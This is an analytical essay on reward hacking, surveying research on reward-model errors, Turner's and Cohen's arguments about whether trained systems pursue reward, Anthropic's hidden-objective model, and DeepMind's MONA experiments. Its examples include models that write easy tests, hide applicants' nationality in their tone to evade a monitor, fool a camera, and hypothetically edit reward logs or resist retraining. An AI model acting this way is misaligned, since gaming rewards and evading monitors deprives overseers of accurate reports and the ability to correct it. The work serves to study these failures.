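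Light-tailed errors aren't enough for safety, though. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimisation keeps improving true quality if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. Quality fell in Gao's experiments, so if those proxies had light-tailed errors, the errors must have depended on quality.

In one of their examples, the reward model scores very good and very bad replies exactly right but adds large random errors to the scores of middling ones. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. An extremely high score could come from an extremely good reply or from a middling reply with a large positive error, and far enough up the scale, the middling replies are much more common. A search for the highest score will then keep returning middling replies, even though the model scores excellent ones correctly.

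Developers can rule out heavy tails by bounding the reward. This is reasonable if extreme scores are always mistakes, but sometimes they are accurate. For example, a share-trading program would not learn to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both received the lowest possible reward.

### Averaging, refreshing and attacking the reward model

Another defence is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and average their scores. If the models make different mistakes, averaging will cancel many of them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the loss caused by imperfect rewards shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. A hundred models would then cause about a tenth of the loss that one would. But averaging can't remove a mistake that all the models share, and models trained on similar comparisons are likely to share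 some.

Bukharin and colleagues say earlier experiments showed that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. Some ensembles also lower a reply's score when their models disagree. In the group's own tests, disagreement between two reward models was a good warning sign of low quality in the attacker's strange replies, where its correlation with quality was −0.70. The correlation was only −0.05 for ordinary replies, so penalizing disagreement would mostly add noise to their scores.

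Developers can also collect fresh comparisons and train a new reward model as the policy changes, which is close to the continued learning that Hibbard adopted after 2001. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If you divide the same total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and refresh the reward model before each one, the final gold reward increases by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

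For example, suppose the coefficients for reinforcement learning are α = 1 and β = 0.4, which are invented values. With a single reward model, the gain peaks at 1.8 when *d* is about 4.5 and falls to zero when *d* is about 12.2. If the developers cover the same distance of 12.2 in four rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the formula gives a gain of 6.8. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it. They assumed that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances simply add up, and they expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short.

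The most direct approach is *adversarial training*, in which developers find inputs that fool the reward model and train it to score them correctly. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their attacker's replies to the comparisons, marked as worse than ordinary replies, and trained a new reward model. They then repeated the process on the new model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the improved reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps, although their best performance was only slightly higher. The process took about three times as much computing as standard RLHF.

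*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) found that training a reward model to resist one kind of attack often protected it poorly against others. The attacks included swapping words, making small spelling changes and inserting irrelevant sentences. Combining training methods worked better, and using the resulting models for RLHF reduced reward hacking. The paper also found that testing with a weak attack can make a reward model look much more robust than it is, so its own search tried 256 altered versions of a text at each of up to 512 steps.

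### Ironing out the squiggles

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, disagreed in 2018 about whether developers could train such errors away. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes the exchange. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by the usual methods to contain "weird squiggles", places where the learned boundary departs from the one people intended. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them and that no practical amount of extra computing would remove them. A stronger optimiser might learn the boundary faithfully, but he thought it would be too powerful for us to assume it had no aims of its own.

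Christiano's best guess was that the networks were too small. A network needs more capacity to classify every slightly altered photograph correctly than to get most of them right. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Davis reviewed the later evidence and thought it favoured Christiano, though he said he was not an expert. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained a classifier of handwritten digits on the most damaging small changes their search could find. An attacker usually had to make changes that were also meaningful to people to fool the new classifier, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 so that it looked more like a 4 or a 7.

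Guy Gaziv and colleagues did something similar with photographs and then tested the results on people. On their scale, two typical photographs differ by about 130. They made changes of up to 30, chosen to fool their adversarially trained networks, and these also changed what people said they saw when they looked for less than a second. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The networks' remaining mistakes had become similar enough to ours that the same changes could fool both.

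These results count against the idea that a trained network must have bizarre blind spots close to ordinary images. They are weaker evidence about images, or futures, far from anything people have judged. One commenter on Davis's essay pointed out that adversarial training requires knowing which changes an attacker can make and what the correct answer is afterwards. Researchers can assume that a photograph of a bird still shows a bird after a tiny change. But a superintelligence choosing among possible futures could change almost anything, and somebody would have to judge how good each result was. The commenter added that people may have adversarial examples too, and Gaziv's experiment suggests that they do.

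So far Christiano has been more right about small changes to images, and Bukharin's two rounds of training are encouraging for text. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about a much stronger search than anyone has run. Defences transfer poorly between attacks, which is a reason to take his prediction seriously, because a powerful optimiser wouldn't be limited to the attacks that developers had trained against.

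### How close this comes to the tiling case

Of the examples, replies that repeat the prompt are the most like tiny smiley faces. Good answers usually share many words with the question, so overlap is a useful clue to relevance. A reply that merely repeats the question has this overlap but doesn't answer it, much as a smiley face has the shape of a smile without a person smiling. In both cases, a scorer gives a high mark to something nobody wanted and its training examples didn't rule out.

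The gibberish and the missing punctuation are harder to compare with anything in Yudkowsky's story. They don't look like poor imitations of a good reply, and they seem to be particular to each model. Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks did not transfer between their two Nemotron reward models, and they found only weak transfer involving the third. A machine that filled the galaxy with the top-scoring object of such a model might produce something that looks nothing like a smile, and that galaxy would be as worthless as the one in Yudkowsky's story.

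These findings support the premise that some things people would reject score higher than the things they want. This was a guess when Yudkowsky drew up his two columns of smiles, and experiments have now shown it in several leading reward models. But the highest-scoring answer in one small reward model's whole vocabulary was "LOVE", and ordinary training often produced good replies with odd habits. A learned reward model can give terrible replies high scores without an optimiser necessarily reaching them.

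The failures also develop differently. In Gao's experiments, quality levelled off and then declined gradually as optimisation increased, so developers who check the replies have time to notice and stop. The tiling AI keeps pleasing its makers until it has the means to replace them, and then its behaviour changes suddenly. The scaling laws don't describe such a jump, which would depend on what the trained system was trying to do and how much of the world it could affect.

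## Whether a trained system pursues its reward

High scores for terrible things are dangerous only if a machine seeks those things out. The smiley-face thought experiments depend on the assumption that one will. In them, if engineers reward an assistant whenever a detector registers a smile, the assistant comes to want smiles or the reward itself.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, argued in 2022 that this doesn't follow. His slogan was that reward is not the optimisation target. He accepted that trained systems do the kinds of things that earned reward in training, but denied that they would become *reward optimisers*, by which he meant systems that reliably prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. A reward optimiser trained on smiles would prefer a false record of a smile to a real smile that went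 unrecorded.

### What a reward does to a policy

RLHF usually relies on *policy-gradient* algorithms, the family that includes PPO. In the simplest of them, called REINFORCE, the policy takes an action *a* in a situation *s*, the training process scores it *R*, and the algorithm changes the network's parameters θ by this rule:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

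The last term is the direction of change that makes the action just taken more likely. The reward sets how far to move in that direction, and the constant η scales every step. The policy may never receive the reward as an input.

Suppose an assistant is equally likely to joke or to apologise when a user's printer jams, and a single parameter controls the balance. With a learning rate η of 1, a joke that earns a reward of 1 raises the chance of another joke from 50% to 62%, and a second success raises it to 71%. An apology that earns 0 changes nothing. Training does not directly reinforce paralysing the user's face, because the assistant has never tried it. Paralysis could still become more likely indirectly if the assistant jokes because it pursues smiles in general and later tries new ways to get them.

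In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. He imagines a person who presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is mostly processing rubbish and bins, so each press strengthens its habits of spotting and carrying rubbish. The robot may later work out that the button causes these changes, but it has no trained tendency to press the button. It would have one if it had been choosing actions because it expected them to be rewarded, since each reward would then have strengthened that way of choosing.

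Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not eventually produce systems that want reward, because training selects equally hard for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is always the only red object in the room, training can't favour wanting reward over wanting to reach red things. Like MIRI, he points to evolution, which selected for passing on genes without making that most people's aim in life.

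Textbooks also contain theorems showing that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner points out that these theorems assume that the algorithm takes account of every possible action. If your brain worked like that, and cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, you would be forced to travel there and take it. Real learners try only some of their possible actions, and an agent that tried them all would soon do something fatal.

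### Four things a smile-rewarded assistant might learn

In a thought experiment, engineers start with a language model that can already write like a doctor, a salesman or a comedian. They add a camera that watches the user's face and gives the model a reward of 1 for each reply followed by a smile. At first the model gets smiles in several ways, such as fixing the printer, telling a joke or praising the user's handwriting. The algorithm strengthens whatever produced each of these replies.

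After a few hundred thousand conversations, most rewarded replies have four things in common. They helped the user, made the user like the assistant, produced a smile, and raised the recorded score. The assistant might have learned to pursue any of these, and the differences would show only in unusual situations:

| What the assistant learned to pursue | Would it point out a costly mistake in the user's tax return? | Would it secretly give the user a drug that causes smiling? | Would it edit the score in the log file? |
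|---|---|---|---|
| Helping the user | Yes | No | No |
| Being liked | If the user would be grateful | If it expected the user to like it more | No |
| Producing smiles | Only if that led to more smiles | Yes | No |
| Raising the recorded score | Only if that led to a higher score | Yes, if it couldn't edit the log | Yes |

It might also learn none of them. A trained network could have thousands of separate habits, such as complimenting people who sound tired, with no goal that unites them. Such an assistant would annoy people in predictable ways, but it would not search for the best method of getting smiles.

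The training data gives some idea of which row is likely. People often frown at useful bad news, so the smile detector will reward an assistant less for being helpful when the news is bad, which pushes it away from the first row and towards the next two. The recorded score differs from the user's actual smiles only when the detector makes a mistake, for example by responding to a poster of a smiling face behind the user. If the assistant can cause such mistakes and gets rewarded for them, training will push it towards the last row. If mistakes are rare, or unrelated to what the assistant did, the data can hardly distinguish the last two rows.

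Whether a system pursues reward also depends on what the network already represents, and Turner has changed his mind about this. In 2022 he thought a system would learn about rubbish, or smiles, long before it learned that reward existed, so reward-seeking would start too late to become its main motive. He has since said he didn't appreciate what a language model learns before reinforcement learning begins. Its training text includes discussions of reward, reward functions and AIs that pursue reward, so it may already be "thinking" about its reward in the first round, and reinforcement learning could strengthen that tendency. It may even have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward, and act accordingly. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, but still predicts that standard training won't produce it by itself.

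### Ice cream and dark rooms

Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the argument, applied it to Yudkowsky's case for doom. Yudkowsky had said in an interview that people evolved to want things like honey and gazelle meat, then invented ice cream and wanted that more. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, replies that evolution gave people brain circuits that deliver reward for sugar, salt and fat. When someone eats ice cream, these circuits respond and that person becomes more inclined to look for it, so the preference can be explained without any mysterious change of goal. Pope's lesson for engineers is "don’t reward your AIs for taking bad actions."

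He admits that this may not be easy when the reward function is itself a learned network that nobody fully understands. How the lesson applies also depends on whether the smile machine keeps learning after release. If engineers stop training the assistant before releasing it, a forced smile can't change it, because no further reward arrives. Hibbard's 2001 machine was meant to go on learning from a fixed recogniser of happiness. For that machine, the first drugged user would be much like the first ice cream. The drug would produce a stronger signal than anything the machine had experienced before, and the algorithm would make the machine more likely to use it again.

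Pope thinks people draw the wrong lesson from evolution because they treat our ancestors' lives as our training and modern life as our deployment. Evolution shaped the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, but each person then learns their preferences from scratch. A modern child who loves ice cream learned that preference by training in a world that contains ice cream. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about whether one trained system will keep its goals when it encounters something new.

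This objection also weakens Turner's use of evolution. Turner needs evolution only as a counterexample to the claim that selecting for something always produces a desire for it, and one counterexample is enough. But if Pope is right, evolution isn't evidence about how often gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of a network's parameters) would produce such a desire.

In the interview, Yudkowsky also gave a new version of the tiling case. He guessed, with many hedges, that a machine trained very hard to predict people might come to like "tiny, little pseudo-things" that meet its definition of a human and are much easier to predict. Pope replied that language models predict text but have no desire to. Your brain also spends much of its time predicting what you are about to see, and you don't sit in a dark room to make the job easier. According to Pope, a language model told that it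 can influence its own future training texts chooses them based on the character that the prompt has given it, rather than simply picking the most predictable ones.

Pope later softened the part of this argument about humans, because brains seem to use some signals, such as predictability, as part of their reward. His point about language models is better evidence, though it concerns training a model to continue text. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, strengthens whatever gets good results, and a system that plans for results may adopt some of them as goals.

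### Can a very capable agent ignore its reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach almost the opposite conclusion from Turner's. They analyse an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. Suppose people send it a large reward whenever something in the world satisfies them. The agent could conclude that its goal is to bring about what satisfied them, or that its goal is to have the reward sent. Nothing it observes can refute the second idea, because the reward is its only evidence about the goal.

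The smile assistant's reward could come from people smiling or from a number in the log. Suppose the agent starts out 99% confident that it comes from smiles. Every ordinary smile also raises the number, so both hypotheses predict the same reward, and after a million smiles the agent is still 99% confident. It could settle the question by editing the log once. Suppose the edit takes as much time as producing one smile, and control of the log would be worth 1,000 smiles if the reward comes from the number. (These figures are invented.) The expected benefit of the experiment is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 smiles, so a rational agent runs it, sees the number go up, and no longer needs people to smile.

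*Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's summary of the work, describes a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind outcompeting people for energy and leaving none for growing food. The agent would presumably use the energy to make its reward more secure.

The argument is valid for an agent that already chooses actions to increase its future reward and is only uncertain where reward comes from. Turner denies that most trained systems are like this. An assistant that simply cares about smiles isn't wondering whether its real goal is the log file. It might know that editing the log would trigger further training and refuse for that reason, as most people refuse to try heroin even though they expect it to feel wonderful.

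Cohen uses an example to argue that a capable agent can't be indifferent to reward. In it, an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to find out what scores points in each game and then do more of that. It must therefore be trying to discover the source of reward, and an agent that finds this strategy useful in games would probably use it elsewhere.

This shows that some tasks require an agent to pay attention to its score, but not that the agent must value the score more than anything else. People who play video games try hard to work out the scoring, but few break into the console to change the total. One of Cohen's critics made the same point, saying that a player may chase points out of competitiveness. Cohen replied that the deeper reason doesn't matter if the behaviour is the same. The behaviour is the same inside the game, but the reason matters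 once the agent can easily change the total without playing.

Cohen also rejects the comparison with people. He argues that we have inborn drives, so our lack of interest in maximising reward is weak evidence about a system whose goals come entirely from reinforcement. But a modern language model's goals don't come entirely from reinforcement either. It has learned a great many habits from human text before reinforcement learning begins, and the KL penalty keeps it close to them. Cohen allows that keeping an agent close to an imitation of people might avoid his conclusion. He expects the method to become much less useful once reinforcement learning produces superhuman abilities, since an agent that has to stay close to human behaviour can't make full use of them.

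The kind of algorithm also matters. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to a discussion forum, records a dispute between Turner and the writer Gwern Branwen, who thinks many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. Turner's argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods like the one above, where reward affects the policy only through training. Other systems predict how much reward each possible plan will bring and choose the plan with the highest prediction. If such a system has an accurate model of the log file, and the reward it predicts is the number in the log, it will choose the plan to edit that number. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every possible plan, but he doubts that real systems are becoming more like it. Nobody in the exchange had a theorem that settled how many practical algorithms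 make reward the target.

### Why unpredictable doesn't mean safe

Turner treats his argument as a reason to worry less about wireheading, but Yudkowsky accepts much of the premise and finds it alarming. In item 16 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, he says that training hard on an exact objective doesn't create a system that pursues that objective in new circumstances. He adds in item 17 that nobody knows how to put a particular goal inside a system or check that it is there. Different goals can produce the same behaviour, as with Bensinger's imagined diamond-maker.

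He thinks the outcome would be no better if training did work as people hope. People can be fooled, drugged or replaced, so a signal that depends on their reactions isn't a reliable record of whether an action was good. Human judges also make systematic mistakes, which a system that predicted their ratings perfectly would learn too. *AGI Ruin* therefore describes two routes to catastrophe. A superintelligence will either want its reward and seize the source, or want something else that its makers didn't choose.

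Turner has accused Yudkowsky of assuming in his list that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. That isn't quite fair, since Yudkowsky says the opposite in item 16, and in the passage about seizing the signal he starts by supposing that a system did learn to want it. He and Nate Soares later used the point about unintended goals as a chapter title, *You Don’t Get What You Train For*, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

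The second route needs more support than the first. If engineers can't predict what a system will want, they can't promise that it will be safe, but it doesn't follow that nearly everything it might want is deadly. Yudkowsky thinks it does follow, because there are a vast number of possible goals and few of them include keeping people alive. Pope answers that a network trained on human text doesn't draw its goals from that whole range. Engineers can most easily instil behaviour they have many examples of, and human writing contains an enormous number of examples of people helping one another and almost none of anyone filling space with pseudo-humans.

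Pope's answer makes the first row of the table more plausible for a language model than for a machine trained on smiles alone. It is less reassuring about the second row, because human writing also describes many people who want to be liked.

### Why people and chatbots don't act like reward maximisers

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, offers an explanation for why most people aren't ruthless if powerful learners tend to become so. He thinks the reason is a part of the brain's reward system that he calls *Approval Reward*. When a friend seems pleased with you, it feels good immediately. The response then extends to situations where she isn't there but you imagine what she would think, which is why people can feel proud of following a rule when nobody is watching.

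Byrnes also uses it to explain long-range plans. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class because she wants to be a doctor has never experienced the rewards of being one. She keeps going because she is proud of the plan now and can tell her friends about it. Someone saving for a car gets similar immediate satisfaction from saving each month.

You can't get this effect just by rewarding a machine for good behaviour. If you secretly press a reward button whenever you notice your robot following the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules", and to break them whenever it is sure you aren't looking. If the robot can see you press the button, he expects it to want the button pressed and eventually to grab it. With a smile detector in place of the button, these two robots would resemble the cases in the second and fourth rows of the table.

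Byrnes thinks the robot's reward depends only on what happens outside it, whereas Approval Reward in humans also responds to a person's own thoughts and plans. If you plan to cheat your friend and imagine her reaction, the thought can feel bad before you have done anything. A smile detector can't respond to a plan before the assistant carries it out.

Byrnes says language models act as though they had something like Approval Reward because they learned to imitate people who have it. Optimists take their good behaviour as a sign that alignment may be manageable, while pessimists think the behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side because he doesn't expect language models to become the kind of general intelligence he worries about. He expects that to come from reinforcement learning agents, which get their abilities by finding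 out what works. They would lack Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it into the reward function, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

One reader replied that engineers already build sophisticated systems that aren't ruthless maximisers and will probably continue to. Byrnes answered with the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level and whose only goal is to win. He said nobody knows how to make a superhuman Go player by any other kind of method, and he suspects the same may be true of running innovative companies.

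AlphaZero is a good example of ruthlessness but not of reward-seeking. It searches for winning moves and has never looked for a way to alter the record of who won. A successor that ran companies might pursue profits just as single-mindedly without trying to falsify the accounts, although it could discover that falsifying them also works. Byrnes's prediction doesn't depend on Turner being wrong, because a machine could be dangerous by ruthlessly pursuing its task without pursuing the reward used to train it.

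Human approval also has weaknesses. A reader told Byrnes that he had deliberately replaced the imaginary person whose approval he sought with a fictional character, and soon felt proud of selfish acts that he would once have felt nothing about. Another wondered whether an AI with Approval Reward would learn to fool people to get their approval. Byrnes said he also had strong concerns about this and couldn't promise that the idea would work.

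### A model that learned what reward models like

Until recently this argument was almost entirely about imagined robots. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built a language model with a hidden aim of the relevant kind. They trained it on documents that described biases in reward models, including a supposed tendency to score recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit only some of these biases, leaving others that it had read about but had never been rewarded for acting on.

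The finished model also exploited the held-back biases. If it had only learned a separate habit for each rewarded bias, it would not have done this. It had learned something more general, roughly to do whatever it believes reward models like. So a trained system can pursue its scorer's approval in cases where doing so has never been rewarded, as the smiley-face thought experiments require.

The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such an aim, since Marks and colleagues gave the model the information about reward models and then rewarded it for using that information. The model also pursued approval by writing answers it expected to score well, not by trying to get into the computer that stored the scores, as a wireheader would.

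Evidence from models that nobody designed to pursue reward is harder to interpret. Some now write about wanting a high reward while they work on a problem, and many find ways to pass a test without doing the job it was meant to check. Turner counts the second behavior as specification gaming, because a model that writes the expected answers into its program is still trying to pass the test. In his view, a mention of reward could mean at least four things. The model might be using "reward" loosely for doing well, repeating how AIs talk in the text it has read, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing it for its own sake.

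A better test gives the system a choice between finishing the task and getting the reward. Turner has said it would count against his view if a system chose reward without the task more than 70% of the time across many kinds of task, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. The system would also have to learn this behaviour from standard training, without being told to maximise reward or shown how. The closest existing result is an Anthropic experiment in which models that had learned to flatter and cheat very rarely went on to tamper with their own reward. Turner reads this as support for his view, and it is, but only for the models and the kind of tampering that Anthropic tested.

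### What would be left of the three failures

If Turner is right, there is much less reason to expect wireheading. It requires the system to pursue the reward itself, which is the least likely of the four results on his account, though a language model trained on text about reward could still learn to do so. Tiling in its original form also becomes less likely, because a system that isn't pursuing a high score from the detector has no reason to look for objects that the detector misclassifies. A different kind of tiling remains possible, because the system might form its own concept of a smile that includes tiny smiley faces, even if the detector would have rejected them.

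Turner's argument barely affects the face-paralysis scenario, which requires only an AI that wants real smiles. He expects systems to end up valuing things that regularly accompanied reward, so his argument gives no reason to rule out such an AI. Whether smiles would be among those things depends on what else the engineers rewarded and what the model had learned before they began rewarding it.

One of Turner's own arguments implies that this failure would be harder to correct. He says that a robot that cares about tidying up will leave the reward button alone, because pressing it would turn the robot into something that no longer tidies. An assistant that cares about smiles would have the same reason to avoid rewiring itself and to stop its engineers from retraining it to want something else. Pope similarly remarked to Turner that an AI would probably want control of the button to protect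 its values from changes it wouldn't endorse. An assistant that seized the button for that reason wouldn't be wireheading, but its engineers would still have lost control of it.

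## Rating replies and pursuing goals in the world

Even an assistant whose goal is smiles may have no reason to paralyse anyone, because paralysing people takes preparation, and standard chat training never rewards preparation. The episode ends once the training program scores a reply, so a reply earns no credit for helping the assistant score better next week.

Chat training uses a *reply-level* reward, which depends only on the prompt and the text of the reply. A *world-level* reward depends on what happens afterwards, such as how many people end up smiling. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls objectives based on outcomes *consequentialist* and those based directly on actions *deontological*.

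Suppose a manager asks a chatbot how to cheer up the office. One reply suggests a quiz night and another a euphoric drug in the coffee. A contractor comparing the two replies will prefer the quiz, so the reward model learns to give the drug suggestion a low score. A machine rewarded for the number of smiles in the office would do better with the drug. The contractor can object to the method because the reply describes it, whereas a smile counter records only the result.

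### When a slow plan pays

Imagine a machine that can earn one smile per step by telling jokes. It could instead work on a way to freeze people's faces, which earns nothing for 100 steps and then ten smiles per step forever. Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The two totals are

$$\text{jokes} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{freezing} = \frac{10\,\gamma^{100}}{1-\gamma}$$

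The freezing plan is worth more than the jokes only if 10γ¹⁰⁰ is greater than 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.977. A common measure of the horizon, or how far ahead consequences count, is 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly 44 steps at that threshold. With γ at 0.9, the freezing plan is worth less than a three-thousandth as much as the jokes. At 0.99, it is worth 3.7 times as much.

A larger reward lowers the threshold for γ. If the machine could freeze enough faces to earn a million smiles per step, the plan would have the higher discounted return for any γ above 0.871, which corresponds to a horizon of only about eight steps. Discounting therefore discourages slow plans but rules them out only when γ is zero.

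Ending the episode early is more reliable. Without discounting, jokes earn *T* smiles in an episode of *T* steps, and freezing earns 10(*T* − 100) if the episode lasts longer than 100 steps. Freezing earns more than jokes in episodes of at least 112 steps. In an episode of 100 steps or fewer, freezing earns nothing, however large the prize would have been. An episode of ordinary chat training lasts one step if we count a whole reply as one step.

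This protection only limits what training rewards, so a system that picked up a long-range aim in some other way, perhaps from human writing, could still pursue it. It also doesn't prevent methods that work immediately. A robot standing next to you could push up the corners of your mouth in a single step, and it would be rewarded for the smile even with γ at zero.

### Machines that people have rewarded with smiles

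Researchers have built modest versions of Hibbard's machine. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) gave a similar reason for building one, arguing that an AI motivated by the satisfaction people express would be less likely to act against their interests. They worked with Sketch RNN, a program that draws simple pictures of things like cats and crabs. Through a web app, 28 people viewed 334 sketches while their webcams recorded their faces, and a network measured how much amusement, contentment, sadness or concentration they showed.

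A second network learned to predict these expressions from the list of numbers that Sketch RNN turns into a drawing. A third learned to adjust the numbers to increase predicted smiles and reduce predicted frowns. With fewer than 70 examples for each kind of drawing, the system began to draw cats with larger, smiling faces. It did so only because people enjoyed looking at them and it had been optimised to make people smile.

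The new drawings made a fresh group of viewers look significantly more amused and less sad. When another group chose between old and new drawings, they picked the new ones 2,843 times and the old ones 1,770 times. But smiles were a poor guide to the quality of any particular drawing. One person smiled broadly at a scribble, and others smiled at the idea of an AI that draws or at their own faces on the screen.

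In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to infer a simulated taxi's points from the facial expressions and head movements of people watching it. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid the 17 participants according to the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to care, but didn't ask them to teach it anything.

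The taxi then drove for ten new people and used their reactions to work out which objects were valuable. It beat a random driver in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, the set of values it rated most likely by the end would have led it to drive optimally. The taxi used smiles as evidence about what the watcher wanted, whereas the machine in the smiley-face stories has the smile itself as its goal. Because the taxi's goal was to earn points, paralysing the watcher's face would only have deprived it of information.

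Other systems have been closer to those stories. Jaques and colleagues describe a robot language tutor whose reward came from how engaged and pleased children looked. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) describes an agent that watched people through a camera and converted their emotions into rewards. Such work has continued. *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 paper on Haru, a social robot that learns from implicit feedback.

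Both machines combined a reward based on short-term feedback with very few ways to affect the world, so it's hard to say which restriction kept them harmless. The sketch generator could only produce pen strokes. With a long horizon, it might learn to open with a few scribbles so that the later cats looked better, but it could never directly manipulate anyone's facial muscles. The taxi could only move around a grid, and Cui and colleagues point out that its actions had no large long-term consequences.

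Chatbots also get short-term feedback, but their choice of actions is less narrow. Although they only produce text, people act on it, and a chatbot with the right tools can move money or delete a database by writing one line of text.

### Approving of the action

Some researchers want to judge a machine by its individual actions even when its work is long and complicated. Paul Christiano proposed this in 2014 in *Approval directed agents*, which imagines a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Arthur will not take the first step of a plan to freeze people's faces if he expects Hugh to object to it, no matter how many smiles the plan would eventually produce.

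Arthur gains nothing by improving Hugh's mood, because he compares actions by how Hugh would rate them in the same mood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hugh would rate a joke 6 and fixing the printer 7, but hearing the joke would cheer him up so much that he would rate them 8 and 9. An agent that wanted the highest rating Hugh actually enters would tell the joke, because it would get an 8 instead of a 7. Arthur would fix the printer, which Hugh would rate one point higher in either mood. The design therefore needs ratings for actions that Arthur never takes.

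Training against a fixed reward model somewhat limits a system's influence over its evaluator, since a reply can't change the reward model. Feedback from live users lacks this limit, because a system may influence them over repeated sessions.

The drawback is that Arthur can't make full use of a brilliant plan that Hugh fails to appreciate. Christiano thinks people can fix this problem by trial and error, which is much better than discovering too late that they have given a machine the wrong goal.

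### MONA

Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine *myopic optimisation*, which looks only at the immediate reward, with *non-myopic approval*, in which an overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a* with the highest expected value of

$$r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

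where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*. MONA drops every later reward and adds the overseer's approval:

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

Here *s* is the current situation, *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the approval. The agent can still learn to prepare for later work, but only when the overseer can see why the preparation is useful. The overseer has to base the approval on foresight, not on observed outcomes.

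The experiments were on *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent gets an undeserved reward through several steps that would not have earned it separately. In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. It received a reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests and bad code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did better on good, unseen tests.

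In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text whether to lend. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to pass the nationality to itself through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but wrote that an otherwise identical English teacher had "very little disposable income". The MONA model decided about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

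In the third experiment, an agent had to push one block into a hole on a small grid. The episode ended when a camera detected a block going in, but the agent could score twice by pushing another block in front of the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the results DeepMind released for one version, the agent used this trick in 91.5% of episodes at the end of ordinary training. At the end of MONA training, it cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

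In the first two experiments, both methods received the same rewards at the same steps. The MONA models sometimes tried the tricks during training but didn't learn them, because the first step never received credit for the reward it made possible later. This is direct evidence that the horizon matters separately from the quality of the reward, although these were small tasks chosen to show the effect.

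### Steps whose purpose the judge misses

MONA doesn't help when a system can win undeserved approval in a single step. A chatbot can do this by flattering its user in one reply, and a coding agent can pass a weak test by writing the expected answers directly into its program. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep steps small enough to judge properly. That may be difficult with a very capable system, which could do something dangerous in one short step.

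An overseer can also approve of a step without understanding what it is for. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring the result. The trained model soon learned to hide nationality in its tone again, this time to influence the frozen model. Consulting better forecasters could cause the same problem. If the overseer asked a prediction market how useful a summary would be, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a good score without saying why.

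Approval also can't distinguish between two steps that look equally useful, so a system that already has an aim of its own can choose whichever step also serves that aim. MONA removes training's incentive for hidden plans, but a system may have learned to make them in some other way.

These objections make the approver very important, but in the grid experiment the approval came from a perfect judge. Heath replaced that judge with networks that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run had no cheating, but the agent did what was intended in only 11.9% of episodes. This was a tiny pilot with 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. It is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task has hardly begun to explore ways to cheat.

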